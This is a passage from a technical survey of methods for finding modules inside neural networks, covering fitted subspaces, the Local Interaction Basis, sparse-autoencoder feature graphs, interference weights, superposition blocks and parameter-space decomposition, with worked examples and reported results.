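The language experiments used a similar method to separate a sentence's grammar from its meaning. Each sentence had two partners, a paraphrase and a sentence with the same grammatical template but different words, which a language model generated. The researchers then tested whether each block could pick out the right kind of partner from a set made up mostly of the other kind.

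The syntax score is the syntax block's accuracy at finding sentences with the same grammar, minus the meaning block's accuracy at the same task, divided by the former. The meaning score reverses the roles. A score of 0 means that neither block has an advantage, and 1 means that only the intended block succeeds. The table gives the syntax score followed by the meaning score, using only the nearest neighbour:

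| Model | Permutation | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.95, 0.56 | 0.98, 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.94, 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.95, 0.79 |

The paper's text attributes the middle row to GPT-2 XL in one place, but the table's caption and the full results in the appendix both list Pythia 410M. All three models are small by current standards, and the largest has 1.5 billion parameters.

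Rotations account for most of the improvement, and for Pythia 410M a linear map adds nothing to the meaning score. The labels "syntax" and "meaning" may also be too strong. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, so the meaning block could partly be matching vocabulary. Sentences with the same template seldom have identical words in the same positions, but the published examples share small words such as "through" and "when".

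A more basic limitation of both the vision and the language results is that Saha and colleagues did not ablate these blocks and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. They showed that a linear map can separate two kinds of information, which does not establish that the model processes them separately. The motion and colour directions, which predicted well but had almost no effect when removed, are a reason not to infer this. Saha and colleagues also found that the style block better predicted activity in early visual areas of the human brain, and the content block in later ones. This suggests that the blocks capture a meaningful distinction, but it is again evidence about the information they contain, not about whether the model depends on them.

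### Could the map create the modules?

Because *Q* is fitted, the structure found with it might come from the fitting rather than the network. This is a milder form of the problem with unrestricted nonlinear maps, which can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. Saha and colleagues ran several controls.

In the motion and colour networks, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched by the same amounts but in random directions, 100 for each fitted map, averaged 0.0009, so stretching alone does not produce a dissociation. Maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base likewise reduced the ratios to about 1.

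They also tried to separate two properties that cannot be independent. Using handwritten digits in 100 styles, the goal was to put the image's content in one block and the digit's identity in another. Content determines the digit's identity, so the content block cannot exclude it. The method correctly failed to separate these two properties, but it did separate content from style on the same images.

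Together these controls make it unlikely that a linear map can produce any split the analyst asks for, but they don't show that training created the observed split. Shuffling the labels removes the pattern in the data, so this control can't measure how much separation was already present in the images. A network with random weights might preserve enough of the difference between texture and shape for a linear map to find it. Fitting *Q* to an untrained vision model with the correct labels would test this, but the controls don't include it.

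Removing the residual from the motion and colour networks lowered performance by about 15 points on each task, so the two named blocks are not the whole mechanism. Saha and colleagues interpret the residual as holding shared or redundant information. It might also contain a third module that both tasks need, such as one that turns evidence into a response. The index cannot distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't use the effect of removing the residual.

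### A subspace in one layer

*Q* describes a single layer, but a module usually spans several. Recurrent networks are easier to handle because they apply the same weights at every step, and the ablation removes the same subspace each time. In a vision or language model, each layer has its own activation space. Saha and colleagues report that syntax and meaning remain separable in every layer of GPT-2 XL, but this doesn't show that the syntax block in one layer feeds the syntax block in the next.

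Even a perfect double dissociation in one layer can be trivial. Suppose the network reads separate outputs for functions A and B, *a*·*h* and *b*·*h*, directly from its last hidden layer, *h*. If *a* and *b* aren't parallel, a linear *Q* can use these two outputs as coordinates. Setting either coordinate to zero then removes that function's output and leaves the other's unchanged, whatever happened in earlier layers. The limit on the condition number prevents this only if *a* and *b* are nearly parallel.

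The mixing network passes the test this way, although it does not contain two separate paths. Rotating its hidden layer by 45 degrees gives coordinates equal to *y*₁ and *y*₂, and ablating either coordinate affects only the corresponding output.

The recurrent experiments avoid this loophole because both tasks use the same output neurons, and the ablated activity also feeds into later steps. The loophole would matter in the next experiment Saha and colleagues propose, which removes the content block from a vision model and tests whether this impairs object recognition but not texture judgements. In the last layer, two independent linear readouts would be enough to produce that result. The evidence would be stronger if tracing the two blocks back through earlier layers showed that each depends mainly on the corresponding block in the layer before.

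## Deriving the basis from how layers interact

Saha and colleagues' method can separate two functions only after someone has named them. This step would be unnecessary if the coordinates came from the network's own computation. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested such a method, which rewrites each layer's activations along directions that vary across the data and affect the next layer. They hoped that each feature would then interact with only a few features in the next layer, so that modules would show up as clusters in a graph. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the project, calls the outcome "mostly a negative result", because the method worked on small networks but did not help with language models.

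### The procedure

The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. In the last layer, the new coordinates are the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Each earlier layer takes six steps:

1. Subtract the average activation and rotate the axes onto the principal components, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated.
2. Drop the directions along which the activations hardly vary.
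3. Divide each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all have a variance of 1. This is called whitening.
4. For every input, compute the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives how much each feature of the next layer changes when each coordinate of this layer changes slightly. The next layer's features are the ones the method has already found, which is why it runs backwards.
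5. Stack the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions in the current layer, ordered by how strongly the next layer responds to them. Rotate the axes onto them.
6. Drop the directions that get no response, and multiply each of the others by its singular value, which measures the strength of the response.

In one formula, the new coordinates are

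*f̂* = Λ^½ *V* *D*^−½ *U* (*f* − mean of *f*)

*U* is the first rotation and *D* contains the variances along the principal components. *V* is the second rotation and Λ contains the squared singular values, averaged over the inputs. Whitening makes the second rotation possible, because whitened coordinates stay uncorrelated under any rotation.

Step 6 removes directions that principal component analysis (PCA) alone would keep because they vary a lot, even though they have no effect on later layers.

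The method is a variant of the Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq and colleagues derived in a companion paper from a theory about which parameters can change without affecting the network's function. The variant uses Jacobians to the next layer instead of the final layer, which takes less computation and gave similar results.

### A worked example

The previous section described a network that holds its two inputs along directions 53 degrees apart, which no rotation can separate, and returns them as its outputs. Let the inputs be independent, with a mean of zero and variances of 4 and 1. The outputs are then uncorrelated and have different variances, so their principal components are *y*₁ and *y*₂ themselves. The hidden layer changes as follows:

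| Stage | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Original hidden units | *x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂ | 0.8*x*₂ |
| Principal components | 0.99*x*₁ + 0.70*x*₂ | −0.13*x*₁ + 0.72*x*₂ |
| Whitening | 0.47*x*₁ + 0.33*x*₂ | −0.17*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂ |
| Rotation onto the singular vectors | 0.5*x*₁ | *x*₂ |
| Multiplication by the singular values, 2 and 1 | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |

The principal components still mix the inputs, but the Jacobian separates them because the outputs respond twice as strongly to one whitened direction as to the other.

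The rotated two-path network gives the same final row, as does any other invertible linear change to the hidden layer that the next weights undo. This is because, as Bushnaq and colleagues explain, whitening removes every difference between two such versions of a layer except a rotation or reflection. The Jacobian rotates or reflects with the activations, so its singular vectors give the same directions in both versions, and only the signs of the coordinates remain arbitrary.

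This argument requires the singular values to differ. If both inputs have a variance of 1, the outputs respond equally to every whitened direction, so any pair of perpendicular directions is a valid basis. The procedure could return *x*₁ and *x*₂, or their sum and difference. The output layer has the same ambiguity, and the procedure may resolve it differently there, so the graph may have edges between every pair of features. With real data the singular values are never exactly equal, but if they are close, sampling noise can determine the basis. In larger layers, directions with equal singular values can be rotated among themselves, while the others stay fixed.

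The method has a more serious problem in linear networks. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that in a deep linear network, it gives every layer the same coordinates, the principal components of the output. Each feature then connects to exactly one feature in the next layer. The method therefore represents the mixing network as two separate paths, as can any search that is allowed to rotate the outputs. With input variances of 4 and 1, leaving the outputs in their original coordinates would expose the mixing, since both hidden features would connect to both outputs. But that would not help with a linear version of the duck network. If its two counts vary equally but tend to rise together, the method returns their sum and difference as features, although the network computes each count separately.

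The researchers' partial answer is that a linear layer computes nothing new and only passes variables on. On this view, the method should be judged on networks with nonlinear layers, where the Jacobian changes from one input to the next. But they have no proof that the method gives the sparsest interactions in these networks. The singular vectors do so for any single input, but the researchers call using the stacked matrix for a whole dataset a guess.

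### From features to a graph

The new features become the nodes of an interaction graph, with edges between adjacent layers. To measure the strength of an edge, the researchers use integrated gradients. For input *x*, the influence of feature *j* on feature *i* in the next layer is

*A*ᵢⱼ(*x*) = *f*ⱼ(*x*) ∫₀¹ [∂*F*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ at *z* = α*f*(*x*)] dα

*F* is the function that turns one layer's features into the next layer's. The integral averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations.

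Suppose *F* equals *z* up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At *z* = 4 the gradient is zero, which would suggest that *z* has no influence. Between 0 and 4, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the line and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is therefore ¼, and the influence is 4 × ¼ = 1, which is the full value of *F* at *z* = 4.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on the choice of this measure, lists five properties a measure of influence should have. One is completeness, meaning that the influences on a feature add up to its value. Another is that an axis pointing exactly along the activation vector receives all the credit. The post sketches a proof that only integrated gradients have all five. But the line along which these gradients are integrated need not start at zero, and the researchers found no principled way to choose its starting point. A commenter rejects completeness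 and doubts that any sensible measure can have it.

The strength of an edge over the whole dataset is the root mean square of these influences:

*E*ᵢⱼ = √(average of *A*ᵢⱼ(*x*)² over all inputs)

Squaring stops positive and negative influences from cancelling. In a linear layer, *E*ᵢⱼ is the size of the weight multiplied by the typical size of its input feature. The example above therefore has edges of strength 2 and 1, and no edges between the paths.

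The researchers test how sparse the interactions are by deleting edges. Deleting the edge from *j* to *i* means computing feature *i* as if *j* were zero, while every other feature in the next layer still receives *j* as normal. They remove as many edges as possible, weakest first, without letting performance fall below a set level. The fewer edges a basis needs, the more sparsely its features interact. This method can overestimate the number of edges needed if some weak edges matter more than strong ones. Setting features to zero can also produce activations that never occur in normal use.

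### Finding modules in the graph

The researchers wanted modules to have low node-connectivity with the rest of the network. The node-connectivity of two modules is the smallest number of nodes whose removal disconnects them. It measures how many variables pass between the modules, which is close to johnswentworth's idea of a low-dimensional interface. Suppose a module sends one variable to 50 features in another module. Removing a single node cuts all 50 edges between them. If the module instead sent five variables to one feature each, there would be only five edges, but more information could pass.

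Node-connectivity took too much computation, so they used Newman's *Q*, which counts edges. To bring *Q* closer to node-connectivity, they replaced each edge's strength with log(*E*ᵢⱼ/ε), where ε is the strength of the weakest edge that the network needs to stay accurate. Their theory of degeneracy suggests this scale. An edge of strength 1,000ε then counts three times as much as an edge of strength 10ε, instead of 100 times as much. The logarithm does not fix the example above, though, because a variable with 50 outgoing edges still counts 50 times.

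They searched for the division with the highest *Q* using the Leiden algorithm. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) introduced it in *From Louvain to Leiden* to correct a defect in the Louvain algorithm, which can put nodes in the same group even if no path inside the group connects them. In their tests, up to 16 per cent of Louvain's groups were disconnected. Leiden guarantees connected groups and runs faster.

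### Results on small networks

The first test used a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. This is a suitable test because earlier research had worked out how such networks add. These networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combine the waves to get the answer. Different frequencies should interact little, so a good method would put each one in its own module.

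Bushnaq and colleagues trained five of these models and compared the Local Interaction Basis with PCA. The new basis was better at excluding irrelevant features. In each model, they examined the first 25 features between the attention and feed-forward blocks and counted those that received input but affected nothing later. Across the five models, there were 14 such features with PCA and 3 with the new basis.

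The features themselves were cleaner in the new basis than in PCA for only one of the five models. Among the ten most important features in each layer, the researchers counted those with over 90 per cent of their variance at a single frequency. The counts for the five models were 14, 13, 18, 16 and 13 in the new basis and 16, 13, 18, 16 and 5 in PCA.

Interactions across the attention block were sparser than with PCA in all five models, but those across the feed-forward block were sparser in only three. In one model, 133 edges across attention and 82 across the feed-forward block were enough to keep 99.9 per cent accuracy.

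In the model with the simplest graph, the Leiden modules mostly separated the main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. The researchers chose this model for display and adjusted a setting of *Q* that affects module size. The modules in the other models were less clear, and the researchers concluded that their module search was unreliable.

The second test used five networks, with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The networks were only about 47 per cent accurate, while a simple linear classifier gets 41 per cent and a basic convolutional network can reach 87. The new basis gave sparser interactions than PCA in every layer of all five networks. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original with just 25 edges between each pair of layers, although the two hidden layers could have about 3,600 edges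 between them.

It also found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. The direction in the last layer had a 0.932 chance of ranking a random animal and a random vehicle in the right order, close to the whole network's 0.946.

The distinction between animals and vehicles explained only 54 per cent of the variance along this direction, so the direction might have had a second function. To check, the researchers replaced each picture's value along the direction with the average for its correct category, which removed all other variation. Accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, which is good evidence that the direction controls the distinction. The rise doesn't rule out a minor second function, because the benefit of supplying the correct category could outweigh the harm from losing that function.

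### Results on language models

The researchers then tried GPT2-small (85 million parameters) and TinyStories-1M (one million). To stop layer normalisation from connecting every feature to every other, they treated the number it divides by as a separate feature.

In GPT2-small, a token's position in the text explained about 97 per cent of the variance in the first four features. PCA found much the same features. Most of the other features had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but the text that activated it moderately fitted neither description.

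In both the new basis and the PCA basis, the researchers could delete 80 to 95 per cent of the edges in GPT2-small's attention and feed-forward blocks before the model's cross-entropy loss rose by 0.1. They say this rise is fairly large and was chosen only to compare the bases. The new basis needed slightly fewer edges in some layers, but the results were noisy. In TinyStories-1M, it did consistently better than PCA, though its features were still hard to interpret. Neither model's graph showed evidence of modules.

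This is weak evidence that language models lack modules, because the search may have missed them. It often failed on modular addition, where the researchers knew which modules to expect.

### Why it failed

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The method only rotates, stretches and drops axes, so it can never return more features than the layer has dimensions. Apollo Research chose this assumption to start with the simplest version of the theory, and to make a different bet from other work in the field, much of which assumed superposition. The choice was not based on evidence favouring the assumption.

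The three arrows show what happens when the assumption is false. If A, B and C are equally common and the next layer uses all three in the same way, the activations vary equally in every direction and the next layer responds equally to every direction. All the singular values are then equal, so the method does not single out any pair of axes.

This explanation has some support, because the researchers found features from sparse autoencoders, which allow more features than dimensions, easier to interpret than those from their own method. However, this judgement was subjective, and they did not test whether changing the assumption alone would have made their method work.

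Commenters on Apollo's announcement discussed another possible explanation, involving the softmax function that attention uses to decide how much each token attends to the others. When one token gets nearly all the attention, small changes have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would matter. Integrated gradients should reduce this problem, but the researchers had skipped the integral and used only the gradient at the actual activations. This shortcut is exact for ReLU layers if their constants count as inputs, and it was a good approximation for GELU. According to one reply, using gradients along the whole line gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

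Too little data may also have contributed. The second rotation used about 10 million tokens for TinyStories-1M but only 512,000 for GPT2-small, the larger model. However, the researchers did not expect more data to make the method work. They thought that even if they could delete 90 per cent of GPT2-small's edges instead of 80 per cent, the graph would still be too dense for a detailed search for modules.

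In 2024 the group planned to extend the method to layers with more features than dimensions, but later moved on to decomposing the weights.

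## Grouping features when there are more features than dimensions

A change of basis gives a layer only as many coordinates as it has dimensions. The three arrows, 120 degrees apart, lie in a plane, which can contain at most two independent non-zero subspaces, so A, B and C can't each have their own.

Removing one feature therefore harms the others. Projecting out A's direction sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns B from (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 0.87). B's squared length falls from 1 to 0.75, and C's falls by the same amount. The remaining parts of B and C lie on a single line, so then projecting out B also destroys C.

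A linear map that isn't a rotation doesn't help. If we use A and B as the coordinate directions, we can remove A without changing B. But the three arrows add up to zero, so C equals −A − B, and setting A's coordinate to zero turns C into −B.

### Dictionaries of features

The alternative is to estimate how strongly each feature is present and subtract only that feature's contribution. If only B is present, A's strength is zero, so ablating A subtracts nothing and leaves B intact.

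This requires a dictionary, a list of directions that can be longer than the number of dimensions. A sparse autoencoder learns one from a layer's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into strengths *f*ᵢ, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the dictionary directions *d*ᵢ in those proportions to give a reconstruction *ĥ*. A common training objective is to minimise the average of

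‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many entries at once, and λ sets its weight. Including the length of *d*ᵢ stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some versions instead keep only the *k* largest strengths.

The penalty favours the arrows over the neuron axes. Representing B requires strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, if the dictionary contains the two axes and their opposites, but only a single strength of 1 if it contains the arrows.

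The strengths are only estimates, though. If the encoder computes them as dot products, interference halves the estimates when A and B are both present, so ablating A removes only half of that feature.

A transcoder is trained with the same penalty, but it takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output. Its entries therefore describe a step of computation as well as what a layer holds. In either case, the entries can be the nodes of a graph whose clusters are the candidate modules.

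### From dictionary to modules

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built such graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using existing sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. They followed these steps for each prompt:

1. Keep the features that are among the five strongest in their layer at any token.
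2. Connect two features in adjacent layers if their strengths have a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.
3. Delete features that are active on more than 1 per cent of the tokens in a large body of text, because these are too general to interpret.
4. Treat each connected piece of the remaining graph as a candidate module.
5. Set the features in a candidate to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change.

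The prompts covered facts about countries, translations of words and transformations of verbs. Usually only two or three candidate modules had a large effect when removed. When asked for China's capital, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. With the China module removed, its top answers were still capitals, but of other countries (Madrid, Warsaw and Rome). With the capital-city module removed, its top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", each at 12 per cent or less, so it had largely kept the country but lost the kind of fact requested.

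They also tried removing one module and strengthening another on prompts with different wording. Replacing the country produced the answer for the new country 96 per cent of the time, and replacing the type of fact worked 93 per cent of the time. For verbs, the figures were 48 and 23 per cent.

The test of whether the modules were specific removed them and measured the model's accuracy on other questions, all of which it had originally answered correctly. When the modules and questions came from the same task, the test excluded questions about the removed concept and relation.

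| Modules removed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country modules come close to meeting the causal definition, but the verb modules don't, because removing them damages answers about countries almost as much as answers about other verbs.

Deng and colleagues selected modules by hand, which weakens the result. They chose the country modules partly by looking for ablations that changed the answers in the expected way, and they merged several candidates for the other tasks. The success with reworded prompts somewhat reduces this concern.

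The rule for drawing edges can also connect unrelated features. If two features are each active on only one token in a prompt, and it's the same token, their correlation is 1 whatever they represent. And because the residual stream carries information forward, a module may be one variable that appears in the dictionary of each successive layer, rather than a group of parts that work together. Deng and colleagues found that changing only the most influential feature worked less well than changing the whole module (83 per cent for countries, compared with 96), and concluded that many features represent each concept together. But the gap would also appear if copies of one feature were left unchanged in other layers.

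Clustering features by coactivation within a layer has a related weakness. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) connects features of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, if they are active together more often than chance. The Leiden algorithm finds 141 modules across 18 layers, covering at least 96 per cent of the active features in each layer. The paper argues that random coactivation would not produce such distinct groups, but genes that are active together in cells could, even if the network processed each gene separately, just as the correlation between ducks and their shadows gave two unconnected paths high mutual information.

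### Connections that do no work

Edges based on weights avoid this dependence on the data but introduce false connections. Suppose a network has to copy A, B and C to three outputs through the two-dimensional layer. The weight from each feature to an output, known as a virtual weight, is the dot product of their arrows, which is 1 for the matching output and −½ for the other two. The −½ connections are false because they carry only interference.

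If each feature and its output form a group, the three useful connections alone give a *Q* of 0.67. The six other connections still count in a graph. They have half of the total strength, so including them lowers *Q* to 0.17.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers two definitions of these unwanted connections. One compares the network's virtual weights with the ideal weights it would have if its features did not have to share dimensions. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it does not increase the network's error.

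One test compared two small networks, each trained with 100 features in 20 dimensions from a different random starting point. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A second test used 128 features in 16 dimensions. The target computation consisted of eight separate blocks, so the right modules were known in advance. But useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not recover the blocks cleanly.

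In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. They replaced its feed-forward neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights. On the direct path from input to output, the largest weight from the word fragment "IN" favoured "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

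They then ranked the weights by how much each changed the model's predictions. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3 at the end of training, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. This ranking worked much better than ranking by size.

The remaining graph is still dense. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 48 per cent reduced the loss on average. Preserving 90 per cent of the total benefit would require keeping about 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights. That is 8 million weights, more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better basis would help more than a better filter.

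*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a ranking method that separated out the interference weights in a version of the 2025 toy model so well that removing them brought the loss below the intact model's. Whichever ranking one chooses, a search for modules should use a connection's effect on the data rather than its raw size.

### One feature, several entries

A longer dictionary may split a feature instead of capturing a new one. Suppose a network represents a country along slightly different directions in news and in recipes, 30 degrees apart. A single entry halfway between them leaves a squared error of at least 0.067 each time the country appears. Two entries, one for each direction, remove this error while keeping only one entry active at a time, so splitting the feature lowers the training loss whenever the dictionary has a spare entry.

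The penalty can also divide features according to what they occur with. Suppose each input to the two-path network is either 0 or 1. When both inputs are 1, separate entries for *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a total strength of 2. A single entry for "both" points diagonally between them and needs a strength of only 1.41. The autoencoder can lower its penalty by learning three entries: *x*₁ alone, *x*₂ alone, and both. The third belongs to both paths, so no clustering of these entries recovers the two modules.

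The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder can score well on common evaluations while splitting features. Goodfire, an interpretability company, claims that methods that divide the weights instead should not split features.

Some variables have no single best set of dictionary entries. An angle, represented by its sine and cosine, traces a circle in a plane. Four entries spaced 90 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle, and so can the same four rotated by 45 degrees. Both dictionaries have the same average error and penalty, but the closest entries from the two have a dot product of only 0.71. Two training runs could therefore produce different features that span the same plane.

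In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks rely on such planes. In a network that performs modular addition, they kept only the subspace that held the relevant sines and cosines and replaced the rest, over 90 per cent of the dimensions, with its average. Accuracy fell from 100 to 94 per cent. When they removed that subspace instead, accuracy fell to 3 per cent. In this network, a subspace describes the unit of computation better than a list of separate features does.

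### Can the dictionary be trusted?

Different dictionaries trained on the same model can also produce different explanations of the same prediction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), whose subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise", examines a prompt that the model completes with "red". With one published set of transcoders, the graph for this prediction contained only features related to three neurons. With another transcoder, it contained several features that responded most strongly to the word "red". Two of these had output directions that a combination of just four neurons could approximate. The results of a search for modules could therefore depend on which transcoder it used.

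One reply is to compare features by their effects rather than by how similar they look. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes such a test for an image model. The test ablates a feature from one autoencoder, then the matching feature from another trained from a different random seed, and compares the changes in the model's output. Since the second autoencoder may have split the feature, the test also tries a weighted sum of contributions from many features. The same idea could apply to modules. Two dictionaries would agree if ablating corresponding groups of features had the same effect, even if the individual features differed.

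A harder problem is that a dictionary can look meaningful without having learned much. Shi and colleagues cite experiments on sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, including how well a written description of a feature predicts when it is active.

Interpretable features can also appear in a network that has learned nothing. An untrained language model gives each word a random vector. In 256 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 1/√256 ≈ 0.06 in size, so thousands of words can have nearly perpendicular directions. A dictionary trained on these vectors could contain an entry for each word, and each would be easy to interpret. But the meanings would come from the text, since the network has not yet learned to do anything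 with the words.

Any claim that training produced the modules therefore needs a comparison with dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised network. This problem affects behavioural tests less than descriptions of features. An untrained model would not answer "Beijing", so removing a module could not selectively spoil that answer. Selection can still affect behavioural tests, since the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted could control even random networks. The autoencoders in Gemma had a safer objective because they learned to reconstruct activations rather than to produce particular answers.

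### Blocks of overlapping features

Subspaces may still be useful if each one holds a group of overlapping features. Suppose a three-dimensional layer represents five features. A, B and C form the usual triangle in a plane, while D and E point in opposite directions along the line perpendicular to it. Each group has its own subspace, although no single feature does. Projecting out the plane removes A, B and C and leaves D and E unchanged, and projecting out the line does the reverse.

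Elhage and colleagues found arrangements like this in their toy models. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain them by measuring what fraction of a dimension each feature uses. If *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, scaled by how strongly the layer represents it, its capacity is

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes feature *i* itself, so each arrow in the triangle has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. D and E each have a capacity of ½, so the five features use 3 × ⅔ + 2 × ½ = 3 dimensions, which is the number available.

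Scherlis and colleagues prove that total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions. They also prove that a layer reaches this limit only if its features fall into blocks that occupy perpendicular subspaces, with the directions in each block spread evenly through its subspace. Features in such a layer interfere only with others in the same block.

This suggests defining a module as a block within which superposition is confined. The blocks are the connected components of a graph with an edge between any two features whose directions are not perpendicular. Rotating the residual stream preserves dot products, so it doesn't change the blocks. Between two linear maps, stretching is also allowed, so the definition would have to require independent subspaces instead of perpendicular ones.

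The theorem doesn't guarantee more than one block. Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, and all its features that shared dimensions were in one large block. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct their inputs, and these often had many small blocks. So the number of modules under this definition depends on the task and architecture, even when networks use their full capacity.

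Blocks may also group the wrong features. Elhage and colleagues found that features which occur together tend to be perpendicular, because interference between them would do the most harm, while features that never occur together tend to share a block. They trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the members of each set occurred together. Each set formed its own nearly perpendicular basis, so the overlaps were between features from different sets. If one set described animals (fur, ears, eyes) and the other buildings (corners, windows, doors), a block might contain the features for ears and windows.

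Olah, Turner and Conerly found a similar pattern with two sets of 100 features that were never active at the same time. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within them and included very large negative values. Clustering by the size of these weights would tend to group features that are never active together.

One could instead define a module as a set of features that are active together, such as the animal set. Elhage and colleagues suggest that within a suitable part of the data, the active features might not be in superposition, so ordinary subspace methods would work there. But the animal and building modules would use the same ten dimensions at different times, and projecting out those dimensions would destroy both.

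A block also describes only how one layer stores its features. The mixing network stores its two inputs in separate blocks and then combines them, so blocks have to be traced from layer to layer, like the subspaces that Saha and colleagues fitted.

### Are there blocks in language models?

Real text may produce a different arrangement from the toy models. Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then trained autoencoders to compress these records. With only 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights.

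Overlap between related words can be helpful. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so interference from one helps the network reconstruct the other. For 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better with the other words present than from the word alone.

This kind of overlap also uses smaller weights. If each of the 10,000 words had its own direction of length 1, the squared weights would sum to 10,000. Projecting the data onto its 200 main directions of variation gives a sum of only 200, so weight decay favours clusters.

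These clusters look more like functional modules than the blocks that mix ears with windows do. But they are groups of directions that lie close together, and different clusters need not be perpendicular. "December" can overlap with the other months and with "Christmas", which belongs with other holidays. A strict rule that connected every pair of overlapping features could therefore join the whole vocabulary into one block.

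Prieto and colleagues point out that earlier studies found clusters of related features and a circle of months in real language models. This supports grouping by meaning, though the network Prieto and colleagues trained only compresses lists of words. The rotations that partly separated syntax from meaning also give some evidence for perpendicular subspaces, but two broad subspaces are far from a full division into blocks.

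A more direct test would compare the overlaps between all the features in a layer. Suppose 12,000 features of unit length share 2,000 dimensions as evenly as possible. Each feature's squared dot products with the others add up to 5. If that total is spread over all 11,999 other features, the typical overlap is 0.02. If the layer instead consisted of 100 blocks, each with 120 features in 20 dimensions, the total would still be 5, but all of it would come from the 119 other features in the same block. The typical overlap would be 0.2 inside a block and zero between blocks.

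This contrast would be less clear in a real dictionary. Splitting one feature into many similar entries also creates a group with large overlaps, and errors in the estimated directions would leave few dot products at exactly zero. The test would therefore need to tolerate small overlaps and compare several dictionaries trained on the same layer to check whether the blocks persist.

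## Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Blocks of features and subspaces both describe what a single layer represents. But a network computes with its weights, and one part of a computation may span several layers. Some of the researchers behind the Local Interaction Basis therefore began looking for modules in the weights. Shi and colleagues count this approach as one of four families of methods for recovering features. The other three are probes for named properties, dictionaries, and replacements for parts of a network, such as transcoders.

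All the weights of a network, listed in a fixed order, form one long vector θ. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed writing this vector as a sum of parameter components:

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*_C

Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can span neurons, attention heads and layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may lie in many neurons across several layers, but together they are still one vector in weight space. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

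Two components can also share a weight. A weight of 0.7 might be the sum of 0.5 from one component and 0.2 from another, whereas the masks of Csordás and colleagues could only keep or delete entire weights.

Weight components can also separate features in superposition. The matrix that writes features A, B and C into a two-dimensional layer has three columns, one for each feature. If each column is a component, removing A's column removes A and leaves B and C intact, which no projection within the layer could do.

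### Four requirements

There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so the components have to meet further conditions. Let *g*_c(*x*) be the causal importance of component *c* on input *x*. It is 1 if the component is necessary for the output and 0 if it makes no difference. The current version of the method has four requirements:

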